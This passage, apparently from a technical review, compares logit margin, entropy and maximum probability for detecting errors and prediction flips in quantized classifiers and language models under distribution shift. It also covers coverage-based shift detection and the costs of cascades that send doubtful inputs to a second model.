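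When the mixture includes unknown classes, maximum probability and entropy fail at low coverage, which is where a cautious operator would use them. As more images were rejected and coverage fell towards zero, the selective risks of both scores rose almost to the error rate for the whole set.

Softmax can give an unknown object a higher maximum probability than a known one because of how it treats the lower-ranked classes. Suppose a 1,000-class model clearly recognises a known object, with the runner-up's logit 6 below the top one and the other 998 logits 8 below. Each of those 998 classes gets very little probability, but together they get a quarter of it, so the maximum probability is 0.75. Now suppose an unknown object resembles two known classes, so that the runner-up's logit is 2 below the top one and the other 998 are 10 below. The maximum probability is then 0.85.

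Maximum probability and entropy therefore both rank the unknown object as safer, with entropy at 0.78 nats for the unknown object and 2.30 for the known one. The logit margin ranks them correctly, at 2 for the unknown object and 6 for the known one. The margin measures how far the largest logit is above the others, and Liang and colleagues expect this gap to be small for unknown objects.

EVA's softmax scores were already poor on ordinary images. For maximum probability, the average risk was 3.20% over coverages up to 10% and 2.36% over coverages up to 50%, so the most confident answers were not the most reliable. At low coverage, maximum probability had 20 times the margin's risk on ordinary images and 13 times with unknown classes added. Much of the margin's lead therefore probably comes from EVA's logit scale. A tuned temperature might have reduced that lead, but Liang and colleagues did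 not test one.

Another score used the distance in logits to the nearest training examples. With unknown classes added, its average risk over all coverages was 10.8%, better than the margin's 11.7%. On ordinary images it was much worse, at 4.58% against 2.39%, so a score that helps detect unfamiliar objects doesn't necessarily detect mistakes on familiar ones.

### Where the margin loses its lead

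The margin did less well on two natural shifts. For iWildCam, Liang and colleagues added photographs from new cameras to the ordinary test set. For Amazon product reviews, which the classifier sorts into five classes, they added reviews by different users. The table gives the average selective risk in per cent over coverages up to 10%, 50% and 100%.

| Test data | Logit margin | Maximum probability | Entropy |
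|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary | 1.63 / 3.88 / 10.2 | 1.45 / 3.87 / 10.0 | 1.46 / 4.03 / 10.6 |
| iWildCam, with new cameras | 1.84 / 3.21 / 10.0 | 1.38 / 3.61 / 10.1 | 1.34 / 3.94 / 10.6 |
| Amazon, ordinary | 1.11 / 5.31 / 12.5 | 1.14 / 5.13 / 12.3 | 1.15 / 5.06 / 12.1 |
| Amazon, with new users | 1.83 / 6.91 / 14.2 | 1.88 / 6.70 / 14.0 | 1.89 / 6.61 / 13.8 |

With the new cameras, entropy had the lowest risk at low coverage, and the margin had the lowest risk over the first half of the coverage range. On Amazon reviews, entropy was slightly better than the margin except at low coverage. All these differences are small compared with those for EVA. Anyone choosing a score for error detection should therefore test it on the actual network rather than assume that the margin works best under shift.

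The shifts also differed in severity. On Amazon, new users raised the risk for every score. On iWildCam, new cameras supplied 84% of the combined photographs, but the overall risk stayed about the same.

Liang and colleagues also tested ScNet, a classifier trained together with a separate selector that decides when to abstain. On ordinary and distorted CIFAR-10 images, the logit margin did about as well as the selector, and both beat maximum probability. On ImageNet, the margin and maximum probability did about equally well, and both beat the selector. So even on ImageNet, the large gap between margin and maximum probability depends on the network.

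None of these classifiers was compressed. The experiments also measured only how the scores rank predictions, and Liang and colleagues left the choice of threshold for later work. Their curves show which risks are possible on the shifted data if the right threshold is already known. An operator who sets the threshold in advance may get a much higher risk, as in the fog example.

### Confident errors and unequal groups

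Deliberate attacks are the clearest case of misleading confidence. Kalita and Singh altered images slightly to make a classifier fail, then tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones. Maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.37, so the attacked images usually looked more reliable than the clean ones. Checking whether the label and confidence stayed stable under small image changes had an AUROC of 0.83.

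This consistency check also detected errors better than the margin did on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, although it had done worse on clean images. The gain did not extend to kinds of shift that the combined detector was not trained on. Attackers who know about the check can avoid it, but fewer of their attacks then succeed.

A network's internal features may help detect unreliable predictions under natural shifts. Shin and Kim built a score that combines maximum probability with a measure of how typical an image's internal features are for its predicted class. It matched or improved on maximum probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, with the largest gains on natural shifts such as unusual photographs and artistic renderings. They chose all its settings using unshifted data.

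Confident errors often affect some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. One was meant to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

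Jones and colleagues explain the effect of abstaining by giving each answer a signed confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With two classes, the size of this confidence is half the logit margin. Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes the answers closest to zero on both sides, so the accuracy of the rest depends on how many remain in the positive tail relative to the negative one.

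Suppose signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three groups, and the system rejects every answer with confidence below 1.

| Average signed confidence | Accuracy before abstaining | Accuracy after abstaining | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstaining helps the first group more than the second, so the gap between them widens from 24 points to 27. It lowers the third group's accuracy because most of that group's confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and a broader family of symmetric distributions, abstaining always raises accuracy when the initial accuracy is above 50% and lowers it when the initial accuracy is below 50%.

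On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system abstained more. On MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences relate, accuracy rose for every group but by different amounts. When the system answered half the inputs instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets, although average accuracy rose on all five.

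Jones and colleagues tested whether any method of abstaining would widen gaps like these. At each threshold, they kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as under the real scores, but chose them at random, without regard to group. The worst group would have done substantially better under this selection than it actually did.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. Accuracy was then similar across groups before the model abstained, and abstaining raised accuracy for the worst group too. But this method needs group labels during training, which engineers often lack.

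These gaps matter under shift because the mix of groups can change. If a hospital begins to see more untreated patients, the error rate on accepted answers rises even if the scores behave as before within each group. Compression may add to the problem. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, compared accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings and in misleading ones. With simple quantization, the relative gap widened by 2.6 points when weights and activations both had 8 bits and by 12.5 points when the weights had 4. They did not test whether abstaining widened the gap further.

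### Detecting a change in the inputs

An operator can watch for shift without labels by checking how many inputs pass a fixed threshold. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a coverage-based detector:

1. Run the model on ordinary, unlabelled inputs and compute each answer's entropy.
2. Choose ten entropy thresholds that give a range of coverages from 10% to just under 100%.
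3. For each threshold, calculate a lower limit that the true coverage on ordinary data should exceed with high probability.
4. Measure the coverage of each new window of inputs, add up the shortfalls below these limits, and use a statistical test to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The test is necessary because coverage varies by chance in small windows. If the true coverage is 50%, the coverage measured in a window of 50 inputs has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

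Using ten thresholds also helps, because a shift can go undetected at some coverage levels. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the limit held near 90% coverage, while the largest shortfall was near 40% coverage.

The coverage-based detector was tested on three ImageNet classifiers with noise, rotation, zoom, attacks and unusual images. For ResNet-50, its AUROC for separating shifted windows of images from ordinary ones was 0.78 with windows of 10 images, 0.88 with 20 and 0.95 with 50. The strongest competing method, which compares the full distributions of softmax outputs, scored 0.61, 0.73 and 0.87. It matched the coverage-based detector at windows of 500 or more, but had to process the whole reference set each time. With a million reference images, it took 95 seconds per check, while the coverage-based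 detector took less than a thousandth of a second.

This only partly solves the problems above. In the fog example, the system would answer about 52% of inputs instead of 84%, which would probably trigger an alarm. When a tenth of the inputs look like the other class, coverage stays at 84%, so there is no alarm. The detector also cannot identify which answers are wrong or whether one group is affected more than another. On a compressed model, engineers would need to set the limits using that model's own entropies, or the drift caused by compression could trigger an alarm.

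Kalita and Singh's guarantee for single inputs also depends on the data distribution staying the same. They apply six small changes to each image in an unlabelled set and record how far the logits move. They then multiply each image's largest movement by √2, because the predicted class cannot flip if the logit margin exceeds the result. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. For a new image, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the six changes still flips the prediction is at most 5%.

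The guarantee held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs. Under shift, the logits may move further than they did on the original images, so the threshold may be too low. Because the method needs no labels, engineers can repeat it on recent inputs. The underlying inequality applies to any change in the logits, so the method should also work for compression if engineers compare the logits of the source and compressed models instead of the logits before and after an image change. Kalita and Singh did not test this.

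### Tests that combine compression and shift

In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) quantized two models that answer questions about images. They compared maximum probability, here the product of the probabilities of all the words or word parts in an answer, with the score from a small network trained to predict whether the answer was right. The table gives the largest share of ordinary questions that each model could answer at a selective risk of 1%, with the better of two quantization methods.

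| Model and score | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, maximum probability | 23.6% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Idefics3, trained selector | 36.3% | 32.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, maximum probability | 42.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, trained selector | 46.4% | 45.4% | 40.8% |

Kurz and colleagues then tested the models on questions written to trick such models, and on poorer photographs with more conversational questions. Accuracy and coverage fell for both the original and quantized models, roughly in proportion to their results on ordinary questions. The trained selector helped under moderate shift but could not prevent a collapse under severe shift. They did not test the margin or entropy.

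Bouguerra and colleagues ran a much larger study, applying 16 quantization methods to ten models that match images with text. They compared six scores, including maximum probability and entropy but not the margin. They tested how well the scores detected images from unknown classes, rather than errors or flips on known ones. Detection performance had a correlation of 0.994 with classification accuracy, so a quantized model that kept its accuracy usually kept its ability to recognise unknown classes.

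One comparison included only 8-bit builds that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary data. On images with artificial distortions such as noise and blur, these builds were on average 8.9% more accurate than the originals, in relative terms. They were slightly less accurate on natural shifts. These results are consistent with the extra flips that Hu and colleagues found, since some of those flips corrected mistakes. But good results on clean inputs are not enough to show that a build is safe. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of vision systems for robots, gives this as a reason to test quantized models under shift.

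Research on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances, has tested error detection directly. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) measures how well each layer's activations can be predicted from those of earlier layers, and reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for detecting failures. *TCUQ* (2025) tests a related detector on images distorted at five levels of severity. Both methods use more than the output probabilities of a single prediction, so their results don't show which simple score is best. Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* compares confidence and entropy, but only on data without distribution shift.

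*One Model, Two Precisions* fitted error detectors for a quantized language model on one subject and tested them on another. Adding disagreement between quantized copies to the confidence scores changed the AUROC by 0.005 on average across 30 pairs of subjects. This result is little evidence of whether the margin or entropy detects errors better on a new subject.

The closest evidence on flips comes from the reward models of Shewale and colleagues. They pooled ordinary answer pairs with pairs of a correct answer and a deceptive wrong one. With NF4, the share of choices that flipped at each margin in this pooled set stayed close to what their noise formula predicts. We can't tell from these models whether margin or entropy is the better score, because they choose between only two answers.

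No study in this literature has compared margin, entropy and maximum probability on a compressed classifier under shift, with separate results for flips and errors. The flip rate of Core ML's 8-bit ResNet-20 rose from 1.8% on ordinary images to 7.5% on glass-blurred ones. Under the noise model, the margin's AUROC for flips should fall from about 0.98 to 0.91 with this shift if the noise does not depend on the input. A larger fall would suggest that the noise on shifted images is unusually uneven.

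On images from unknown classes, every prediction is wrong before and after compression, so a flip cannot change accuracy, and a perfect flip detector would miss every error where the prediction stayed the same. Researchers also have not measured how often a threshold fixed on ordinary data still meets its target error rate after both compression and shift, or whether compression widens the gaps between groups that abstaining creates. Hu and colleagues released their models before and after quantization, so other researchers could make the missing comparison of scores without training new networks.

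## Checking doubtful answers with a second model

Flagging an answer as doubtful doesn't correct it. An operator can pass the input to a person or use more computation, commonly by running a second model. The second model can run on every input, with disagreement between the two models treated as a warning. In a cascade, it runs only on inputs with a low score from the first model, and its answer is used for those.

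### What the two methods cost

Suppose one run of the source model costs 1 unit, one run of the compressed model costs 0.25, and 10,000 inputs arrive.

| Plan | Compressed runs | Source runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model only | 10,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Cascade, most doubtful 20% sent to the source model | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Source model only | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both models on every input | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |

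Comparing the two models on every input costs more than using the source model alone, while the cascade costs less than half as much. If a cascade reruns a share F of the inputs, its average cost is

cost of the compressed model + F × cost of the source model

Wang, Reviriego and colleagues (2024) give this formula in *Adaptive Resolution Inference (ARI)*, with the same example, 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. When the first model uses 0.25 times the resources of the source model, a cascade uses fewer resources than the source model alone as long as it reruns fewer than 75% of the inputs.

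Savings can be much smaller in practice. In the Qwen3-0.6B experiment by Khan and colleagues, a 4-bit step reads 72% as many bytes of weights as an 8-bit step, because the large output layer stays at 16 bits in both. The cascade therefore saves memory traffic only if it repeats fewer than 28% of the steps. If it repeats 15%, it reads 87% as many bytes as the 8-bit model alone.

The share of inputs that need a rerun also depends on the data. In the earlier fog example, the share of inputs below the threshold rose from 16% to 48%. With the figures in the table, the average compute per input would rise from 0.41 to 0.73.

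### Comparing source and INT8 outputs on mammograms

In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) tested a method that compares two models on every input. They trained four networks three times each to label growths in mammograms as benign or malignant, then converted the trained models to INT8. For each of 384 test images, they calculated the cosine similarity between the source model's two probabilities and the INT8 model's. The similarity is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if the models are certain of opposite classes.

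They then split the images into the quarter with the lowest similarity and the rest, and compared the INT8 model's accuracy on the two groups. They repeated this using INT8 confidence instead of similarity. With two classes, confidence ranks images in the same order as margin and entropy, so the confidence results also apply to those two scores. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on images with a similarity below 0.8.

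| Network | Accuracy gap, by confidence | Accuracy gap, by similarity | Source accuracy, similarity below 0.8 | INT8 accuracy, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.4 points | 30.3 points | 70.1% | 30.7% |
| VGG-16 | 18.8 points | 20.6 points | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 15.4 points | 27.9 points | 52.4% | 44.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.6 points | 31.0 points | 74.5% | 25.5% |

Similarity separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did on all four networks. But in a two-class task, much of this follows from arithmetic. When two models choose different classes, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on any set of flips must add up to 100%. In the last two columns they add up to between 97 and 101%, so nearly all of these images must be flips. (A similarity below 0.8 without a flip is possible, but only if one model gives the class more than 0.87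 and the other less than 0.58.)

When the source model is right on most of the flipped images, the INT8 model is therefore wrong on most of them. If the source model is right on 70%, the INT8 model can be right on at most 30%. For Wide ResNet-50, the source model was right on only about half of the low-similarity images, so the INT8 model's answers there were not much worse.

Calculating the similarity requires running the source model, so its answer is already available to use instead. For ResNet-50, the published figures imply that the INT8 model was right on about 74% of the images left after rejecting the quarter with the lowest similarity. The source model was right on 73.0% of all the images. The source model's own confidence would have been a fairer comparison, but Kotla and Gomez did not test it.

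Similarity also can't detect mistakes that both models make. Among images with a similarity of at least 0.95, the INT8 networks misclassified 22 to 26%.

Comparing the two models makes more sense before deployment, when a hospital can run both on a sample of unlabelled scans, because it will later have only the small one. For ViT-B/16, 94 of the 114 low-similarity predictions came from one of the three training runs, so this check would have identified the bad build. Rane's probe set allows the same check with fewer inputs.

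### Two precisions of the same language model

*One Model, Two Precisions* avoids the objection about using the better model's answer because its better copy already provides the answer. An 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B answers a multiple-choice question, and a second copy of the same weights, at 3 to 6 bits, reads the same question. The disagreement score is one minus the probability that the second copy gives to the first copy's answer. The study selected the 6-bit copy as the best second copy on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

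| Score | Extra cost, in 8-bit runs | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 1.00 | 0.732 |
| Confidence scores and 6-bit disagreement combined | 0.76 | 0.691 |
| Confidence scores and reordering combined | 1.00 | 0.742 |

The 6-bit copy improved on entropy by 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.011. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, it did 0.001 worse than entropy. The gain is probably small because disagreement mostly reflects a small margin, which the first copy's output already shows. The rank correlation between disagreement and entropy was 0.83.

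Rounding does not seem to be a special kind of disturbance either. The study added random noise to the original weights, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding. Disagreement with the rounded copy had an AUROC of 0.550, while disagreement with three noisy copies had AUROCs from 0.531 to 0.649. When the noise was matched separately for each group of 128 weights, the average AUROC was 0.511. The results varied too much between random draws to show whether rounding is better or worse than noise.

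The signal reversed with a 3-bit copy, which answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The distance between its probabilities and the 8-bit copy's had an AUROC of 0.410, so answers on which the copies differed more were more often right. This is because a copy that is nearly guessing differs most from the 8-bit copy when the 8-bit copy is confident, and confident answers are more often correct. Adding further damaged copies didn't help either. A vote among four 4-bit copies had an AUROC of 0.574 and required 2.17 extra runs.

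### Asking the question differently

Reordering the options worked much better. The same 8-bit copy reads the question again with every option moved by one position, and the score is one minus the probability it now gives to its original answer. This raised the AUROC by 0.049 over entropy on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.042 on Qwen3-1.7B. Language models are known to favour certain positions in a list, and a single reading can't show whether the model knows the answer or prefers its letter. The score's correlation with entropy was only 0.47, so the second reading added more new information than the 6-bit copy's did.

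One of the study's examples is a question about a characteristic of a developed country. The 8-bit copy gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.97, and the 6-bit copy gave it 0.96. After reordering, the probability fell to 0.29. False alarms also happen. On a question about pouring milk over cereal, the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.83 to 0.30.

The probability matters more than whether the answer changes. A yes-or-no record of changed answers had an AUROC of 0.657, below that of entropy. Averaging the two readings also raised accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%.

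A model with different training can also provide new information. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores a language model's answer by how improbable its words are under a second model. Over 15 pairs of models on MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50.

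The method fails when the two models make the same mistakes. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal accuracy, and the score's AUROC was 0.42, against 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Two precisions of one model are an extreme case of shared mistakes, which helps explain why the 6-bit copy added so little.

The objection to the mammogram test also applies here. In every pair, the checking model was at least as accurate as the model it checked, and on a multiple-choice question its output also shows which option it ranks highest. An operator could have replaced OLMo's answers, which were 56% correct, with Qwen's, which were 72% correct. The method is more useful for long answers, because reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one.

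Some methods need many more runs. In *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection*, Singhal and Srinivasan (2024) ran an INT8 ResNet-50 up to 50 times per image, leaving out a random part of the network each time. They rejected images whose outputs varied too much around a threshold. Of the 23 rejected images, 15 were wrongly classified, but they tested only 100 images and did not compare the method with the confidence from a single run.

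### Rerunning doubtful inputs on the source model

Cascades of two precisions date from at least 2018. Kouris, Venieris and Bouganis (2018), in *CascadeCNN*, designed hardware that classifies every image at very low precision and repeats the doubtful ones at high precision. For a given accuracy and chip, it processed up to 55% more images per second than a design that uses one precision. The score that selects doubtful images generalises the probability margin to tasks that count an answer as correct if the true class is among the top few. The paper describes the score as a way to find misclassified images, but the rerun can only restore the source model's answer, so it doesn't help when the source model makes the same mistake.

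For this kind of cascade, then, the score should find flips, and the margin is the natural choice. Wang and colleagues set the threshold as follows:

1. Run both models on the same data, without labels.
2. Collect the inputs on which they choose different classes.
3. Find the largest margin the compressed model gave to any of these.
4. In use, rerun every input whose margin is no larger than that.

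On the data used to set the threshold, the cascade gives exactly the source model's answers. On new data it can miss a flip, meaning an answer that compression changed. One low-precision network for reading house numbers changed 350 of 26,032 answers, and the largest margin among those flips was 0.27. If new data resemble the old, the next flip has a 1 in 351 chance of having a larger margin than that. A threshold of 0.13 would have caught 95% of the flips and missed about 18, with fewer reruns.

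With 10-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the cascade used 39 to 42% less energy on three image datasets. On small pictures of clothing, the published energy figures imply that it reran about 7% of the images. Removing more bits reduces the energy used by the first run but causes more reruns, so the savings peak and then decline.

Khan and colleagues tried the cascade on a language model writing solutions, which is harder because one changed token can alter everything after it. On 150 school mathematics problems, the 8-bit model solved 64.0% and the 4-bit model 55.3%. The cascade, which reran at 8 bits the 16% of steps with the highest entropy, solved 62.7% using 87% of the 8-bit model's compute. The sample is too small to confirm a gain over the 4-bit model, since the interval for the gain runs from 0 to 14.7 percentage points.

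The margin might have done better than entropy here. It would have flagged 85% of the steps at which the 4-bit model first departed from the 8-bit one, compared with 58% for entropy when both scores flag the same share of steps. Speculative decoding is also a strong alternative. The 4-bit model proposes several tokens, and the 8-bit model checks them all in one run. Khan and colleagues estimate that this uses 0.85 times the resources of running the 8-bit model alone and reproduces its output exactly.

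### Sending doubtful inputs to a larger model

A larger model can correct mistakes that the source model would repeat. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for any two models. The system should send an input on when

chance that the second model is right − chance that the first model is right > c

where c is the price of a second run, measured in errors.

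The best inputs to send therefore depend on the second model. In the earlier example, input C had one strong rival to its top class and input D had eleven weak ones, so only C is worth sending to the source model. But a larger model that is right on 90% of inputs would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% on C and from 45% to 90% on D, so D is the better choice.

If the second model is equally reliable on every input, ranking by the first model's chance of being right is optimal, which again favours maximum probability. Jitkrittum and colleagues list three cases in which this fails. The second model may be a specialist that is good on only some inputs. Some labels may be random, so that neither model can predict them. The data may also have shifted, so that the first model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*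 (2026) describes this last problem as largely unexplored.

A cascade also needs a first score that helps identify mistakes. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) paired small and large models to grade students' work, and cut costs by 49 to 81%. For two of the three pairs, the loss of grading quality was too small to distinguish from chance. The third pair showed a clear loss because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

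### Routing at equal cost

*One Model, Two Precisions* sent questions from Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 49.5% correctly, to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 67.5% correctly and used 3.2 times as much compute per question. The next table shows the whole system's accuracy when each score is used to pick the 20% of questions to send. The last column shows the accuracy entropy would give if the same total compute were used to send more questions.

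| Score used to pick questions | Accuracy, 20% sent | Extra cost per question | Accuracy of entropy at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.0% | 0.64 | 53.9% |
| Entropy | 53.9% | 0.64 | 53.9% |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 54.7% | 1.40 | 59.3% |
| Reordered options | 56.7% | 1.64 | 61.3% |

Reordering picks the best questions to send to the larger model, but running it on every question costs more than sending 20% of them. The same money would cover sending 51% of the questions if entropy were used to choose them. Even choosing that 51% at random would give about 58.7% accuracy, which is still better than reordering.

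The same figures also suggest that the entropy cascade is less accurate than assigning questions to the two models at random with the same compute. The cascade runs the small model on every question, including those it then sends to the larger model, while random assignment runs only one model per question. With the compute the cascade uses when it sends on 20% of questions, random assignment could give 29% to the larger model, and its accuracy would be 54.7%, compared with 53.9% for the cascade. Random assignment is also more accurate when the cascade sends on 10, 30 or 50%.

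If the larger model needs R times as much compute as the smaller one, a random split can send it R/(R − 1) times as many questions as a cascade that uses the same total compute. For R = 3.2, that is 1.45 times as many. To match the random split, a cascade that selects questions by entropy would have to gain at least 1.45 times as much accuracy per question sent as random selection does, but the best ratio in the study was about 1.27. With the same accuracies, the cascade would begin to outperform the random split at an R of about 5.

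### The reward-model cascade

Shewale and colleagues tested a cascade in which the second model needed about five times the resources of the first. The task was to pick the best of 32 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A 4-bit reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored all 32. An unquantized 8-billion-parameter model then rescored the top candidate and every other candidate whose score was within half a noise unit of the top score.

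The small model picked a correct solution for 80.0% of the problems and the large one for 81.8%. The cascade reached 81.5%, or 84% of the gap, while sending 25.3% of the comparisons with the leader to the large model. It used an estimated 52% less compute than scoring everything with the large model. Randomly splitting the problems between the two models with the same compute would recover only about 35% of the gap, so the cascade was clearly worthwhile here.

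The margin rule's success did not depend on its noise formula. Rescoring a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, with the same total number of rescorings, was 0.35 points more accurate, although the interval for the difference just reaches zero. It also chose the same candidate as the large model on 59.5% of the problems, compared with 56.1% for the margin rule and 36.5% for rescoring at random. Both rules concentrate on candidates near the top, but the margin rule lets the number vary between problems, which brought no benefit.

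Quantization caused more than half of the gap. The unquantized 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% without any rescoring and ran as fast as the 4-bit version on Shewale and colleagues' hardware, so an operator with enough memory could have recovered 0.99 of the 1.73 points by not quantizing. Using the unquantized model to rescore the 4-bit model's small-margin candidates recovered 0.79 of those 0.99 points, which confirms that most of the loss from quantization was among those candidates.

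### When a free score is enough

The margin takes no extra computation, and for almost any number of checks it is enough for finding flips. It detects them nearly as well as the noise model allows, and only running the source model settles whether an answer has changed. An operator who can run the source model on every input doesn't need the compressed one, but an operator who can run it on only a small share should choose the inputs with the smallest margins.

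Whether option reordering or entropy is the more efficient way to find errors depends on how much compute the second model uses. In the Qwen3 routing test, reordering the options reached 56.7% accuracy by sending 20% of the questions to the second model, while entropy would need to send about 32% to match it. Reordering requires an extra run of the small model for every question, so it uses less compute overall only if the second model uses more than about eight small-model runs' worth of compute per question.

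With these two models' accuracies, the best choice depends on the price of the second model. If it costs less than about five small runs, the operator does better to use it directly on as many questions as the budget allows. If it costs between about five and eight, entropy is the better way to choose which questions to send it. Above eight, which would include most human reviewers, it is better to ask the small model every question twice and send fewer of them on. If there is no second model or reviewer, a reordered run is still worthwhile on multiple-choice tasks, since it improves both the answers and the choice of which ones to withhold.

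These compute figures come from one pair of small models and a weak uncertainty score that needs no extra model run. A better score of this kind would lower the amount of compute at which a cascade becomes worthwhile, and an extra run would add less.
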